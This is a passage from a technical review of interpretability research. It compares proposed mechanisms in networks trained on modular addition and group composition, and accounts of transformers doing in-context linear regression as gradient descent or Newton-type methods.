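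The transformer ablations have the same gap. Those with reported losses all act on the MLP activations or the logits, after attention has finished, but the Clock, the Pizza and Gromov's formula differ mainly in what happens before that point. All three pass the test that keeps only each neuron's waves in a + b. For the Clock and Gromov's formula, this keeps exactly the useful signal. In the Pizza, the signal also has a factor of |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which the ablation replaces with its average, 2/π (about 0.64). For p = 113, the signal for the weakest pairs rises from 0.014 to 0.64 of the maximum, while the signal for pairs with a = b falls from 1 to 0.64. The weakest pairs usually account for most of the loss, so this ablation should improve a Pizza network too. The 77% improvement therefore shows that waves in a + b carry the answer, but it does not show how the network produced them.

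A test of step 4 has to intervene upstream. One could make every attention head attend equally to a and b, then measure the signal at frequencies 35 and 52, where two heads form products. The signal should collapse if the heads supply the multiplication, but change little if the MLP does most of it.

### Two algorithms that pass the same ablations

Step 5 failed in practice when two teams studied the same task and reached different conclusions. The task is composition in a group, which is a set with an operation that combines any two elements into a third and that can always be undone. Addition mod p is one example. Another is S₅, the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other, and the order matters, unlike in addition.

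Chughtai and colleagues proposed an algorithm based on representations. A representation assigns a matrix to each element of a group, so that multiplying two elements' matrices gives the matrix for their combination. For addition mod p, each frequency k gives a representation that assigns to a the rotation by the angle 2πka/p. In their algorithm, the network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, and multiplies the result by the inverse of the matrix for each candidate c. The logit for c is the trace of the final matrix (the sum of its diagonal entries), and it is largest when c is correct. For addition, this algorithm reduces to the rotation account of Nanda and colleagues.

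Their main network for S₅ used two representations. The standard representation consists of 4 × 4 matrices, and the sign representation is +1 or −1, depending on whether an even or odd number of swaps produces the rearrangement. The network's loss was 2.38 × 10⁻⁶. Removing the standard representation of the product from the MLP activations raised the loss to 7.55, and removing the sign representation raised it to 0.0009. Replacing the neurons with the entries of the predicted matrices lowered the original loss by 70%.

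In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the setup and found no evidence of matrix multiplication except for the sign. They argue that the neurons detect cosets. A coset is the set you get by combining one fixed element with every member of a subgroup, such as all rearrangements that move object 5 to place 1.

A neuron can detect this coset with simple arithmetic. Suppose the first rearrangement moves object 5 to place m, and the second moves whatever is in place n to place 1. Together they move object 5 to place 1 exactly when m = n. The neuron receives 2m − 6 from the first input and 6 − 2n from the second, so its preactivation is 2(m − n), which is zero only when m = n. When m > n, the neuron is active and raises the logits of the candidates that don't move object 5 to place 1. A second neuron, with the signs of its inputs reversed, does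 the same when m < n. Pairs like this for all 25 combinations of object and place identify the rearrangement.

The ablations can't separate these accounts. The 25 yes-or-no answers are the entries of a 5 × 5 permutation matrix, and each entry equals 1/5 plus a combination of the 16 entries of the standard representation. Removing the standard representation of the product therefore also removes the coset information, and keeping only that representation preserves it. Stander and colleagues also show that counting shared cosets produces logits that correlate with the trace.

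Their own removals are no more selective. They trained 128 networks on S₅ and scored each neuron by how nearly constant its preactivation is within cosets. When they deleted the neurons that cosets did not help to explain, 126 networks kept their accuracy and the other two fell to 98% and 99%. This shows that coset neurons are sufficient, but over 99% of neurons passed the cutoff for coset neurons, so the test removed very little. With stricter, more informative cutoffs, the median network could lose 42 of its 128 neurons without losing accuracy.

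### Attempts to separate the accounts

Stander and colleagues then designed interventions around specific properties of the coset circuit. Averages over the 128 networks are:

| Intervention | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Exchange the left and right embeddings | 1% | 4.76 |
| Reverse the sign of both inputs to the neurons | 100% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Reverse the sign of the left input only | 0% | 22.39 |
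| Replace ReLU by the absolute value | 100% | 3.69 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Add noise with mean 1 | 88% | 0.029 |
| Add noise with mean −1 | 98% | 0.0021 |

All of these results fit the coset account, but some would fit almost any account. For example, exchanging the embeddings should also ruin a network that multiplies matrices, because the order of multiplication matters in S₅.

They give most weight to the test that replaces ReLU with |x|, because they see no reason for the representation algorithm to predict a lower loss. However, ReLU(x) = ½x + ½|x|, so if the ½x parts cancel across neurons, as in the networks of He and colleagues, the replacement doubles the logits. Doubling a logit gap of about 13 would lower the loss from around 10⁻⁶ to around 10⁻¹², close to the measured value. The lower loss is good evidence that the ½x parts cancel, but any mechanism in which they cancel would produce it.

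Two observations that involve no intervention distinguish the candidate mechanisms better. First, preactivations are nearly constant on cosets, which the representation algorithm doesn't predict. Second, the output weights of neurons tuned to the same coset have an average correlation of 81.4%, compared with −0.2% for neurons tuned only to related subgroups, even though the latter often share a representation.

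Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, then added the missing control. They repeated the interventions on a network for which the coset account can't hold and got results in the same direction. They conclude that passing an intervention test supports an explanation only weakly, though failing one can count strongly against it.

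Their own account combines the earlier two. Each neuron's input weights come from a single representation and are also constant on cosets. Both teams had missed how the neurons fit together. In the standard representation, the 120 matrices permute five evenly spaced vectors. A complete circuit has 25 neurons, one for every ordered pair of these vectors, and they all project the vectors onto the same line. In the coset example, this means that every neuron uses the same list of five numbers (−4, −2, 0, 2, 4). The five vectors add up to zero, so the ½x parts of ReLU cancel exactly in a complete circuit, as the absolute-value result requires.

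This account also explains why networks learn the standard representation far more often than its product with the sign representation, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues because the two have matrices of the same size. The smallest suitable set of vectors for the product has ten members instead of five, so a complete circuit takes 100 neurons rather than 25. Wu and colleagues found that the size of this set predicts how all the representations of S₅ rank by how often networks learn them, whereas the size of the matrices does not.

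The accounts were tested against each other by turning each one into a program that proves a lower bound on a network's accuracy. The program builds an idealized network from the explanation and calculates its margin on each input pair. It then bounds how far the real network's logits can differ from the idealized ones. The real network is certain to be correct on every input pair whose margin exceeds this difference. If an explanation leaves many weights unspecified, the program must assume the worst case for them, which lowers the accuracy bound.

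They ran the programs on 100 networks trained on S₅, all with essentially perfect accuracy:

| Basis of the proof | Average proven accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every input | 100% | 2.20 s |
| Cosets alone | 0% | not reported |
| Combined account | 50.4% | 0.75 s |

The zero for cosets doesn't refute the coset account. Wu and colleagues note that the account is true but incomplete, and that their translation of it into a proof may have been needlessly pessimistic.

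The 50.4% is an average. The proof gives nearly 100% for about half the networks and 0% for the others. In many of the failures, inspection showed that the circuit itself departed from the account. Some circuits lacked neurons for certain pairs of vectors, and in others the neurons didn't share a line. Yet the neurons in all 100 networks satisfied both of the earlier descriptions, so checking neurons one at a time would not have revealed that the account was incomplete.

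## Comparing abstract algorithms

By the last of the six criteria, two networks match if one abstract algorithm describes both, whatever their weights, frequencies and activation shapes.

The idea has a background in cognitive science, where David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can describe a system:

| Level | Question | For modular addition |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | What problem does the system solve? | finding (a + b) mod n |
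| Algorithmic | By what steps? | combining waves, or looking up the pair |
| Implementational | What carries out the steps? | particular weights, attention, ReLU or squares |

All networks with 100% accuracy agree at Marr's computational level, and so does a lookup table. McCracken and colleagues apply Marr's levels retrospectively to explain why earlier papers disagreed. Those papers used "algorithm" for what happens at a single frequency, such as the Clock or the Pizza, whereas McCracken and colleagues use it for the whole network's strategy. They place their own proposal at the computational level, but it fits the algorithmic level better, since a lookup table solves the same problem through different steps.

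### The exact theorem

Their proposal is a loosened version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem applies when the modulus n is a product of factors that have no common divisor, such as 91 = 7 × 13. The remainders on division by 7 and by 13 then determine a number mod 91 completely. To add 60 and 41 mod 91, one can work with the remainders alone:

- Mod 7, the inputs are 4 and 6, so the sum is 3. The possible answers are 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on.
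- Mod 13, the inputs are 8 and 2, so the sum is 10. The possible answers are 10, 23, 36, 49 and so on.

Only 10 is on both lists, and it is the correct answer because 60 + 41 = 101, which is 10 (mod 91). Each list is a coset, which for modular addition is the set of all numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by some divisor of n.

Waves can detect cosets. For n = 91, a wave of frequency 7 repeats every 13 numbers, so its value depends only on the remainder mod 13. Likewise, the value of a wave of frequency 13 depends only on the remainder mod 7. McCracken and colleagues sketch a network in which each coset has one neuron, and the neuron's bias keeps it inactive unless a + b belongs to that coset. The correct answer then receives contributions from two neurons, one for each factor, while every wrong answer receives a contribution from at most one.

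This sketch requires neurons that receive a wave in a + b. First-layer neurons receive separate waves in a and b, so the network would need one neuron for every pair of remainders. The total would be 13² + 7² = 218 neurons, still far fewer than the 8,281 of a full lookup table.

The theorem offers no such shortcut for a prime modulus like 59 or 113. McCracken and colleagues at first expected networks to learn it for composite moduli, and in early results networks preferred frequencies that divide the modulus. But many networks learned only one such frequency, along with others that had no exact cosets, and neurons behaved alike for both kinds of frequency, so the researchers loosened the definition of a coset.

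### Step size and approximate cosets

Let g be the greatest common divisor of the frequency k and the modulus n. The step size is

d = (k/g)⁻¹ mod (n/g),

where the inverse is the number that gives 1 when multiplied by k/g, mod n/g. Adding d to the input moves the wave forward by the smallest possible fraction of a cycle. If one reads a neuron's weights in the order 0, d, 2d and so on, the wave makes one smooth cycle, whatever its original frequency. This is the same reordering that turned frequency 14 into frequency 1 for p = 113, where d is 105, or eight places back. (The printed definition of the remapping has d and its inverse the wrong way round, which would produce frequency k² instead of 1.)

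An approximate coset around a number c is a run of neighbours in this order:

{c − ud, …, c − d, c, c + d, …, c + vd}, with u and v between 1 and n.

A coset's members may be far apart as numbers, but they are close on the wave's circle. If g is greater than 1, all the members of an exact coset occupy the same position on the circle.

McCracken and colleagues illustrate the difference with a neuron of frequency 11. For n = 66, the frequency divides the modulus, so g = 11 and the circle has only six positions, each holding 11 numbers. For n = 67, which is prime, each of the 67 numbers has its own position. The step size is 61, or six places back. Here are some values of the wave cos(2π·11a/n):

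| a | 0 | 6 | 30 | 60 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n = 66 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | −1 |
| n = 67 | 1 | 0.996 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.51 | −0.999 |

For n = 66, the wave has the same value at every multiple of 6. For n = 67, its value falls gradually along the sequence 0, 6, 12, 18, .... In both cases the wave is positive for 33 numbers, which form three whole cosets when n = 66. When n = 67, they are 0 and the 16 nearest numbers on either side of it along the circle.

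### Theorem 4.4

McCracken and colleagues state in their main theorem (Theorem 4.4) that a simple neuron in the first layer is active on an approximate coset that contains the correct answer, because its preactivation is largest on approximate cosets that contain a and b. They also state that neurons in later layers are active on linear combinations of approximate cosets.

The proof of the first part relies on steps adding up. Suppose a neuron's input weights peak at s for a and at t for b. The phase constraint then makes its output weights peak at s + t. If a is i steps from s and b is j steps from t, then a + b is i + j steps from s + t. For example, take a neuron with n = 67 and k = 11 whose input weights both peak at 0. The inputs 6 and 12 are one and two steps away, so the preactivation is 1.98, close to its maximum of 2. Their sum, 18, is three steps away, and the neuron's output weight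 for candidate 18 is 0.96.

The conclusion is weaker for inputs further from the peaks. A simple ReLU neuron without a bias is active for about half of all input pairs. In about half of those cases, the correct answer is more than a quarter of the way around the circle from the peak of the output weights, so the neuron lowers that answer's logit. The activations in these cases are mostly weak, but they make up about 29% of the neuron's total activity. The theorem still holds for them because the definition allows an approximate coset to extend around the whole circle.

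### From one neuron to the whole network

McCracken and colleagues call the abstract algorithm the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. It first chooses a set of random frequencies whose size grows like log n. For each frequency, it then creates sinusoidal neurons whose phases pick out different approximate cosets containing the answer. The output layer adds the neurons' contributions, and the answer is the candidate that is close to the peak at every frequency.

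One of their trained MLPs for n = 91 has main clusters at frequencies 35, 25 and 8. Frequency 35 shares the divisor 7 with the modulus, so its cluster has exact cosets, while the other two do not. With equal amplitudes, the three waves would give these scores for 60 + 41:

| Candidate | k = 35 | k = 25 | k = 8 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10** | 1 | 1 | 1 | **3** |
| 23 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
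| 36 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 1.40 |
| 49 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.12 |
| 54 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 2.41 |

Frequency 35 can't separate 10, 23, 36 and 49, because they all leave remainder 10 when divided by 13. The other two frequencies separate them. The strongest wrong candidate is 54, which is fairly close to the peak on all three circles. The exact theorem would rule it out, since its remainders are wrong for both factors, but the approximate version only gives it a lower score than the correct answer.

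McCracken and colleagues also checked that the clusters behave this way in the trained network. When they increased both inputs by 2, each cluster's contribution to the logits shifted by about 4, as expected if the cluster tracks the sum. They found similar patterns in the logits of the Clock and Pizza models released by Zhong and colleagues. In the Pizza model, for instance, where p = 59, a cluster with frequency 15 has step size 4, and a neuron that is strongly active at a is also strongly active at a ± 4.

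### The preference for exact cosets

If networks approximate the theorem, we might expect them to favour exact cosets when these exist. McCracken and colleagues trained 5,000 networks for n = 66, with one or four hidden layers, and report this preference in every architecture. In a further 500 seeds per architecture, the clusters at frequencies 22 and 33 had substantially fewer neurons than the others. The circles for these frequencies have only three and two positions respectively, so a few neurons are probably enough to cover them.

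A network can show a preference for exact cosets without having learned the exact theorem. For n = 66 = 2 × 3 × 11, the theorem needs one frequency for each factor, such as 33, 22 and 6. With equal amplitudes, these would give a margin of 0.16, because neighbouring positions on the 11-position circle have similar cosines. Replacing 22 with frequency 1, which has no exact cosets, raises the margin to 0.58. This may be why networks mix frequencies that have exact cosets with ones that don't.

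For n = 91, the frequency counts showed no such preference. McCracken and colleagues count the preference at n = 66 as strong evidence that training pushes networks toward learning something like the theorem, and the lack of one at n = 91 as strong evidence that networks learn the same thing for prime and composite moduli. Because they count both outcomes in favor of their account, neither can support it much. The two results may still be compatible, since the smallest circle for n = 91 has seven positions, so exact cosets would save fewer neurons.

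### Whether the template excludes anything

A template loose enough to cover every known solution may exclude nothing, and then it would mean little that two networks both fit it. Parts of the proposal are open to this objection. In their proof, McCracken and colleagues remark that all sinusoidal functions satisfy Theorem 4.4. The second part of the theorem is looser still. Any list of numbers can be written as a sum of waves, so "linear combinations of approximate cosets" excludes nothing unless one also limits the number of frequencies.

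McCracken and colleagues also apply the template to the fine-tuning neurons, which have half-integer frequencies. They consider these neurons covered by approximate cosets, although the paper's definition of the step size assumes a whole-number frequency.

In *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues describe the algorithm even more broadly, as composing a small number of sinusoidal features, a description that no longer mentions cosets.

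Still, the full template does exclude some ways of solving the task:

| Mechanism | Fits the template? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | no | its weights are single spikes, and one cosine explains only 1.8% of their variance for p = 113 |
| Ordinary addition, then subtracting n if needed | no | its weights form a straight line, not a wave |
| A mechanism that fails without nearly all frequencies | no | a number of frequencies that grows like log n must be enough |
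| Simple neurons with unrelated output phases | no | they don't favour the correct answer |
| Gromov's formula with a few frequencies | yes | all its neurons are simple |
| Disc and torus | yes, both | the template leaves the relation between the two input phases open |

The second row is a real alternative, because a network with three ReLU neurons can compute ReLU(a + b), ReLU(a + b − n + 1) and ReLU(a + b − n). The second value minus the third is 1 if a + b is at least n, and 0 otherwise. Subtracting n times this difference from the first value gives the remainder s. If the logit for candidate c is 2cs − c², which needs a bias on each output, it is largest at c = s. For n = 7 with inputs 3 and 5, the three values are 8, 2 and 1, so s = 8 − 7 × (2 − 1) = 1. This network is always correct and uses no waves. The template could therefore have been false, but the cosine fits, substitution tests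 and frequency counts described earlier support it.

Those tests also support a more specific claim than the template. The Clock as Nanda and colleagues described it, with waves in a + b before the nonlinearity, would also fit the template, because its neurons respond to approximate cosets containing the answer. The fits of simple neurons in the first layer count against this version of the Clock. The Clock and the Pizza can therefore be two instances of one algorithm even if one of them describes the trained networks poorly.

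Gromov's full formula uses every frequency, so it doesn't fit the template taken literally. It fits if we treat the extra frequencies as optional, which is reasonable because the formula also works without them. The formula and the transformer then match, provided that the transformer's neurons are simple. But the match doesn't predict how well the network performs on nearly opposite inputs. That performance depends on the relation between the input phases.

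McCracken and colleagues conjecture that approximate cosets are universal in networks that learn any group operation. Their evidence covers modular addition, and they rely on Stander and colleagues for permutations. They call the lack of tests on the groups in between a core limitation. Wu and colleagues later found that the coset account of permutation networks is true but incomplete, which suggests that a universal account based on cosets would also leave out important structure.

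### Two open questions

The drop in the number of frequencies with a learned embedding remains unexplained. McCracken and colleagues ask whether training proceeds very differently, and whether the network learns something significantly different that they and earlier researchers have missed. If the network does, the claim of a single algorithm would need revision, because it covers networks both with and without a learned embedding.

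They also don't know how many neurons each frequency needs. Their theorem on random frequencies assumes that each cluster already produces a clean wave, so it gives only the trivial lower bound of one neuron. For squaring neurons, three or eight per frequency are enough, depending on the construction. For trained ReLU networks, the number probably depends on how the phases are arranged, which varies between clusters for unknown reasons.

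### Comparing algorithms without describing them

Sun and Toneva's more formal approach doesn't require anyone to write down the shared algorithm. They define an interpretation as a high-level description of a network's computation. A network implements an interpretation if one can map its components onto the description's steps so that changing a component has the same effect as changing the corresponding step. Two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

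To allow for degrees of similarity, they measure the Hausdorff distance D between the two sets of implementations. Each implementation in either set has a distance to the nearest implementation in the other set, and D is the largest of these distances.

The definition works only if one first fixes the level of detail. Sun and Toneva prove that without a fixed level, any two networks with the same outputs have equivalent interpretations, because one can describe both as a single step from input to output. For modular addition, a lookup table would then match any formula network with the same logits. This is the extreme form of the looseness objection, and it applies to any comparison of abstract algorithms.

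Since nobody can list all the implementations, Sun and Toneva relate D to the similarity of the networks' hidden representations. Let R be the error that remains after the best linear map from one network's representations to the other's, or the reverse, whichever is larger. The maps may not magnify their inputs. The bounds are

D ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + R + 2ω + δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ,
D ≥ (R − δ₁ − δ₂ − Δ) / (L + 1).

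The other terms are:

- κ₁ and κ₂ measure how far apart two implementations of the same interpretation can be.
- δ₁ and δ₂ limit the error when one predicts the outputs linearly from each layer's representation, or the representation from the outputs.
- Δ limits the difference between the two networks' outputs.
- ω limits the information about the circuit that its representations lose.
- L limits how much a small change in the circuit can change the representations.

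The upper bound is informative only for fairly detailed interpretations. An abstract algorithm that doesn't specify phases and frequencies has very different implementations, so κ₁ and κ₂ are large and D can be large even if R is zero. The lower bound is never informative. A lemma in the paper's appendix shows, under the same assumptions, that R never exceeds δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ, so the numerator is never positive and the bound adds nothing to the fact that a distance can't be negative.

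The case for the method thus rests mainly on its experiments, which use a score called congruity. For each of two networks, Sun and Toneva create variants that should have the same interpretation, for example by altering components that don't affect the task. They then check how often a network's representations are closer to its own variant's than to the other network's. The score is 1 if this happens half the time, which means the two groups are indistinguishable, and 0 if it always happens.

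Sun and Toneva first tested congruity on transformers whose algorithms were known. They wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 transformers for each. Congruity was high between transformers with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so it also reflected how similar the algorithms were. However, they trained the variants to respond to interventions in the same way as a hand-coded original, which may make variants of one algorithm more alike than networks that learn it independently.

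The second experiment tested two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which should end with "Mary". Earlier studies had found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia models. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Two pairs of models from different families scored higher than expected, and it is unclear why.

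A third experiment compared two tasks within GPT-2, predicting tokens and identifying parts of speech. Their congruence was 0.48 for tokens in general and higher for closing brackets and the punctuation at the end of a sentence.

Sun and Toneva did not test modular addition. One could compute congruity for the analytic solution and the transformer, but the result would depend heavily on the choice of variants. Altering a network's unused components does not change its frequencies. Waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated, so no linear map can predict one from another. Two transformers that differ only in their seeds and share no frequency would therefore score close to 0, although hardly anyone would say they use different algorithms.

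A fairer test would compare a large collection of transformers trained from different seeds with a large collection of formula networks that have random phases and the same number of randomly chosen frequencies. This assumes that all the trained transformers implement the same interpretation, which is part of what the comparison is meant to find out. The theoretical bounds would help little, because the outputs don't determine the hidden activations. In the formula, the logits can account for only 40% of the variance in a squaring neuron's activation, since the rest consists of waves that don't depend on a + b.

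If the transformers' clusters are discs, the two collections would probably not be fully congruent, because a linear map can turn a torus into a disc but not the reverse, and R uses the larger of the errors in the two directions. Adding formula networks with equal input phases to the second collection would raise the score. The tester would therefore have to decide beforehand whether disc and torus count as two implementations of one algorithm.

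## A second case: gradient descent inside transformers trained on linear regression

All the known wave solutions to modular addition resemble one another, so modular addition could be an unusual case. In-context linear regression is a useful check because it doesn't involve waves. Researchers have also compared hand-derived weights with trained transformers on this task, and they disagree about what the transformers do.

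In-context learning means learning a task from examples in the input, with no change to the model's weights. In the regression version, each prompt contains pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) with yᵢ = w·xᵢ. The vector w is not shown and is new for every prompt. The transformer has to predict y for a new x.

*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) trained a transformer on this task with 20-dimensional inputs. On a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1, its error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. This is close to least squares, which picks the w with the smallest total squared error on the examples and is exact after 20 examples. Many algorithms lead to the least-squares answer, so the low error doesn't show which one the transformer implements.

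### One attention layer as one gradient step

Gradient descent approaches the least-squares answer gradually, by moving a guess for w in the direction that reduces the error fastest. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, wrote down attention weights that perform one such step. They use linear self-attention, which omits the softmax. Each example is one token e, with x stacked on top of y, and the new input is the token (x, 0). The layer adds to each token e

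P Σᵢ (W_V eᵢ) (W_K eᵢ · W_Q e).

If the initial guess is w = 0, the construction is simple. W_K and W_Q keep only the x part of a token, W_V keeps only the y part and reverses its sign, and P multiplies by η/N, where N is the number of examples. The last entry of the new token then becomes −(η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ·x). Reversing the sign gives the prediction

ŷ = (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ·x).

For comparison, the squared error and its gradient are

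L(w) = (1/2N) Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)², ∇L(w) = (1/N) Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ.

At w = 0 the gradient is −(1/N) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, so one step with learning rate η gives w₁ = (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ. The prediction w₁·x is the same expression as the attention output.

Take the one-dimensional examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), so that the hidden w is 2, with η = 0.2 and a new input of 3:

- Attention gives −0.1 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = −3, so the prediction is 3.
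- The gradient at 0 is −5, so w₁ = 1 and the prediction is also 3.

The correct answer is 6. The layer also updates the example tokens by subtracting w₁'s predictions from their y values, which changes 2 and 4 to 1 and 2. A second identical layer then takes another gradient step using these new values, and the prediction rises to 4.5. One step with η = 0.4 would have reached 6 exactly, but the learning rate is part of the weights, so it can't be adjusted for each prompt.

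### How closely trained layers match

Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear layer on prompts with ten examples and ten-dimensional inputs. They compared it with the constructed layer, after tuning that layer's learning rate, in three main ways:

- **Predictions:** the distance between the two outputs on 10,000 new tasks.
- **Sensitivity:** the gradient of each prediction with respect to the new x. The prediction is linear in x, so this gradient is the w that the layer has in effect inferred from the examples.
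- **Interpolation:** the loss of a layer whose weights are the average of the trained and the constructed ones.

The match held at all three levels. Interpolation is the most demanding of the three, since averaging two good sets of weights often gives a bad one. In modular addition, averaging two neurons with opposite phases gives weights of zero. For linear regression, the average worked after one correction for a symmetry in the weights. Multiplying W_K^T W_Q by a number and dividing P W_V by the same number doesn't change the layer's output.

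The trained layer also resembled gradient descent outside its training range. Larger inputs raised the error of both by the same amount. Both diverged when applied repeatedly, but improved steadily over 50 repetitions when von Oswald and colleagues scaled each update by 0.75.

Depth and softmax weakened the match:

| Trained network | Predictions and sensitivity | Interpolation |
|---|---|---|
| One linear layer | match one gradient step | works |
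| One linear layer applied twice | better than two gradient steps, match GD++ | works with GD++ |
| Five different linear layers | better than five gradient steps, match GD++ | mostly fails |
| One softmax head | do not match | not reported |
| Two softmax heads | much closer, but still a higher loss | not reported |

GD++ is a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs before each step. To match five different layers, it needs a separate pair of constants for each layer. The failed interpolation in this case doesn't show that the mechanism differs, because rescaling in one layer can compensate for rescaling in another, and the simple correction doesn't account for this.

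When attention scores are small, softmax turns a score s into a weight roughly proportional to 1 + s. The 1 adds an unwanted average over all the examples, which a second head can subtract. This explains the softmax result, and the trained heads did show this pattern. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) likewise finds that softmax attention with at least two heads approximates a gradient-descent predictor with such an average removed.

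### What a proof adds

*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma, 2023) proves which solution is best for the single linear layer. When inputs and hidden vectors are drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution and y includes noise, every set of weights that minimizes the training loss makes the layer output η Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ·x), with one particular value of η.

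The proof begins by rewriting the loss as a constant plus the average squared distance between the w implied by the layer and the ridge-regression solution. Ridge regression is least squares with a penalty on large weights, and it is the best possible predictor here. It requires inverting a matrix, which a single linear layer can't do. The best approximation available to the layer is one gradient step.

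As the noise goes to zero, the expression for η becomes 1/(n + d + 1) for n examples in d dimensions. The remaining error, on the same scale as before, is (d + 1)/(n + d + 1). For 40 examples in 20 dimensions this is 0.34, compared with 0.0006 for the transformer in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, so one gradient step can't explain that network.

If d is at least 2, the theorem fixes the parts of the two matrix products that affect the prediction, up to the scale factor used in the interpolation test, because yᵢ(xᵢ·x) splits in only one way into a factor that depends on the example alone and a factor that also involves the new x. The result is much stronger than any available for modular addition, where the maximum-margin theorem requires the phase constraint but leaves the individual phases free.

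Training isn't guaranteed to reach the lowest possible loss. Mahankali and colleagues describe a concurrent proof by Zhang and colleagues that an idealized form of training does reach it.

However, the match is better evidence of the layer's limits than of a tendency toward gradient descent. Mahankali and colleagues show that the best single layer still takes one gradient step for *linear* regression even if a random neural network generates the y values. If the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, the best layer takes a preconditioned step, which multiplies the gradient by a fixed matrix.

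### Gradient descent or Newton's method

No such proof covers the deep softmax transformers that come close to least squares. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, argue that these networks resemble Newton's method rather than gradient descent. Least squares requires the inverse of the matrix S = Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ, and the iterative form of Newton's method improves an estimate M of this inverse:

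Mₖ₊₁ = 2Mₖ − Mₖ S Mₖ.

In the example above, S = 5 and the guess for w is 10M. Starting from M₀ = 0.1, the predictions for x = 3 are:

| Newton iterations | Prediction | Gradient steps with the same prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 5.625 | 4 |
| 3 | 5.977 | 8 |
| 4 | 5.9999 | 16 |

The last column is exact. Whenever M₀ is η/N times the identity matrix (here 0.2/2 = 0.1), k Newton iterations give the same answer as 2ᵏ gradient steps with learning rate η. The two algorithms therefore pass through some of the same predictions, and we can distinguish them only by how quickly they reach them.

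Fu and colleagues measured this speed in a 12-layer transformer with eight softmax heads per layer. They froze the network and trained a separate linear output for each layer to get predictions from it. They then found, for each layer, the number of Newton iterations or gradient steps that produced errors with the highest cosine similarity to the layer's errors. A second measure, based on the inferred w, gave the same trends.

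Between layers 3 and 9, each layer added about three Newton iterations. By the correspondence above, each layer multiplied the number of gradient steps by roughly eight, whereas the construction of von Oswald and colleagues adds one step per layer. Plain gradient descent therefore describes these layers poorly.

Further evidence comes from stretched data, where the inputs had 100 times more variance in half the directions than in the other half. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps on these data. The transformer still matched about 21 Newton iterations, the same number as for unstretched data.

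This comparison narrows the choice to a family of algorithms. BFGS, another fast method, also matched the layers linearly, so Fu and colleagues claim only that the transformer approximates some second-order method, one that uses the curvature of the error as well as its slope.

They also prove that a transformer can perform k Newton iterations with k + 8 layers. But with 12 layers, this construction performs only four iterations, while the trained network matched 21. The proof shows that transformers can run Newton's method, but its construction doesn't describe the trained network.

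### One update rule with two names

GD++ brings the hand-derived solution closer to the trained transformer. Before each gradient step, it multiplies every input by I − γXXᵀ, where the columns of X are the example inputs. This shrinks the inputs most along the directions in which they vary most. If the inputs are twice as spread out in one direction as in another, and each step shrinks the wider spread by a third, the ratio between the spreads falls from 2 to 1.45, 1.15, 1.03 and 1.001 over four steps.

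*Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (2024) proves that GD++, with suitable constants, converges at a rate that normally only second-order methods achieve. So although its name suggests gradient descent, GD++, which von Oswald and colleagues found in deeper linear networks, belongs to the same family as the algorithm Fu and colleagues found in softmax networks.

In *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025) directly examined the weights of linear attention-only transformers they had trained to fill in a missing block of a matrix, a task that includes linear regression. One head per layer was enough, and each layer's weight products were almost diagonal, with only three numbers that varied between layers. The update rule they extracted reproduced the activations after each of four layers, with a mean squared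 difference below 0.0006. This is stronger evidence than a match in predictions alone, because the comparison covers every number in each layer's state.

For a single missing number, the extracted rule is the same as GD++, but Lutz and colleagues reject that name and call it EAGLE. They argue that gradient descent searches for a parameter, which training never reveals to the transformer, and that the rule is closer to a Newton-type method combined with direct prediction. Both groups accept the same formula, so their disagreement is about the abstract algorithm.

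Lutz and colleagues also prove fast convergence, but for constants of 1/3 and 1, whereas the trained networks have about 1 and 1.9. The trained values are relative to the largest matrix in a training batch. For a matrix of that size, a first constant of 1 would erase the strongest direction instead of shrinking it. The proof therefore doesn't directly cover the trained weights.

### Tests that neither account passes

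Gradient descent and Newton's method both multiply Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ by a matrix that depends only on the inputs, so doubling every y doubles the prediction and leaves the relative error unchanged. One can test a transformer for this property using only its outputs. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) trained a 12-layer transformer on regression problems with 20 examples in five dimensions, then changed the distribution of the y values while keeping the same kind of inputs. The transformer generalized much worse than gradient descent. The paper infers that the network doesn't run a standard numerical algorithm, and the result is also evidence against the network running Newton's method exactly. Either method could still approximate the network well on data like those seen in training.

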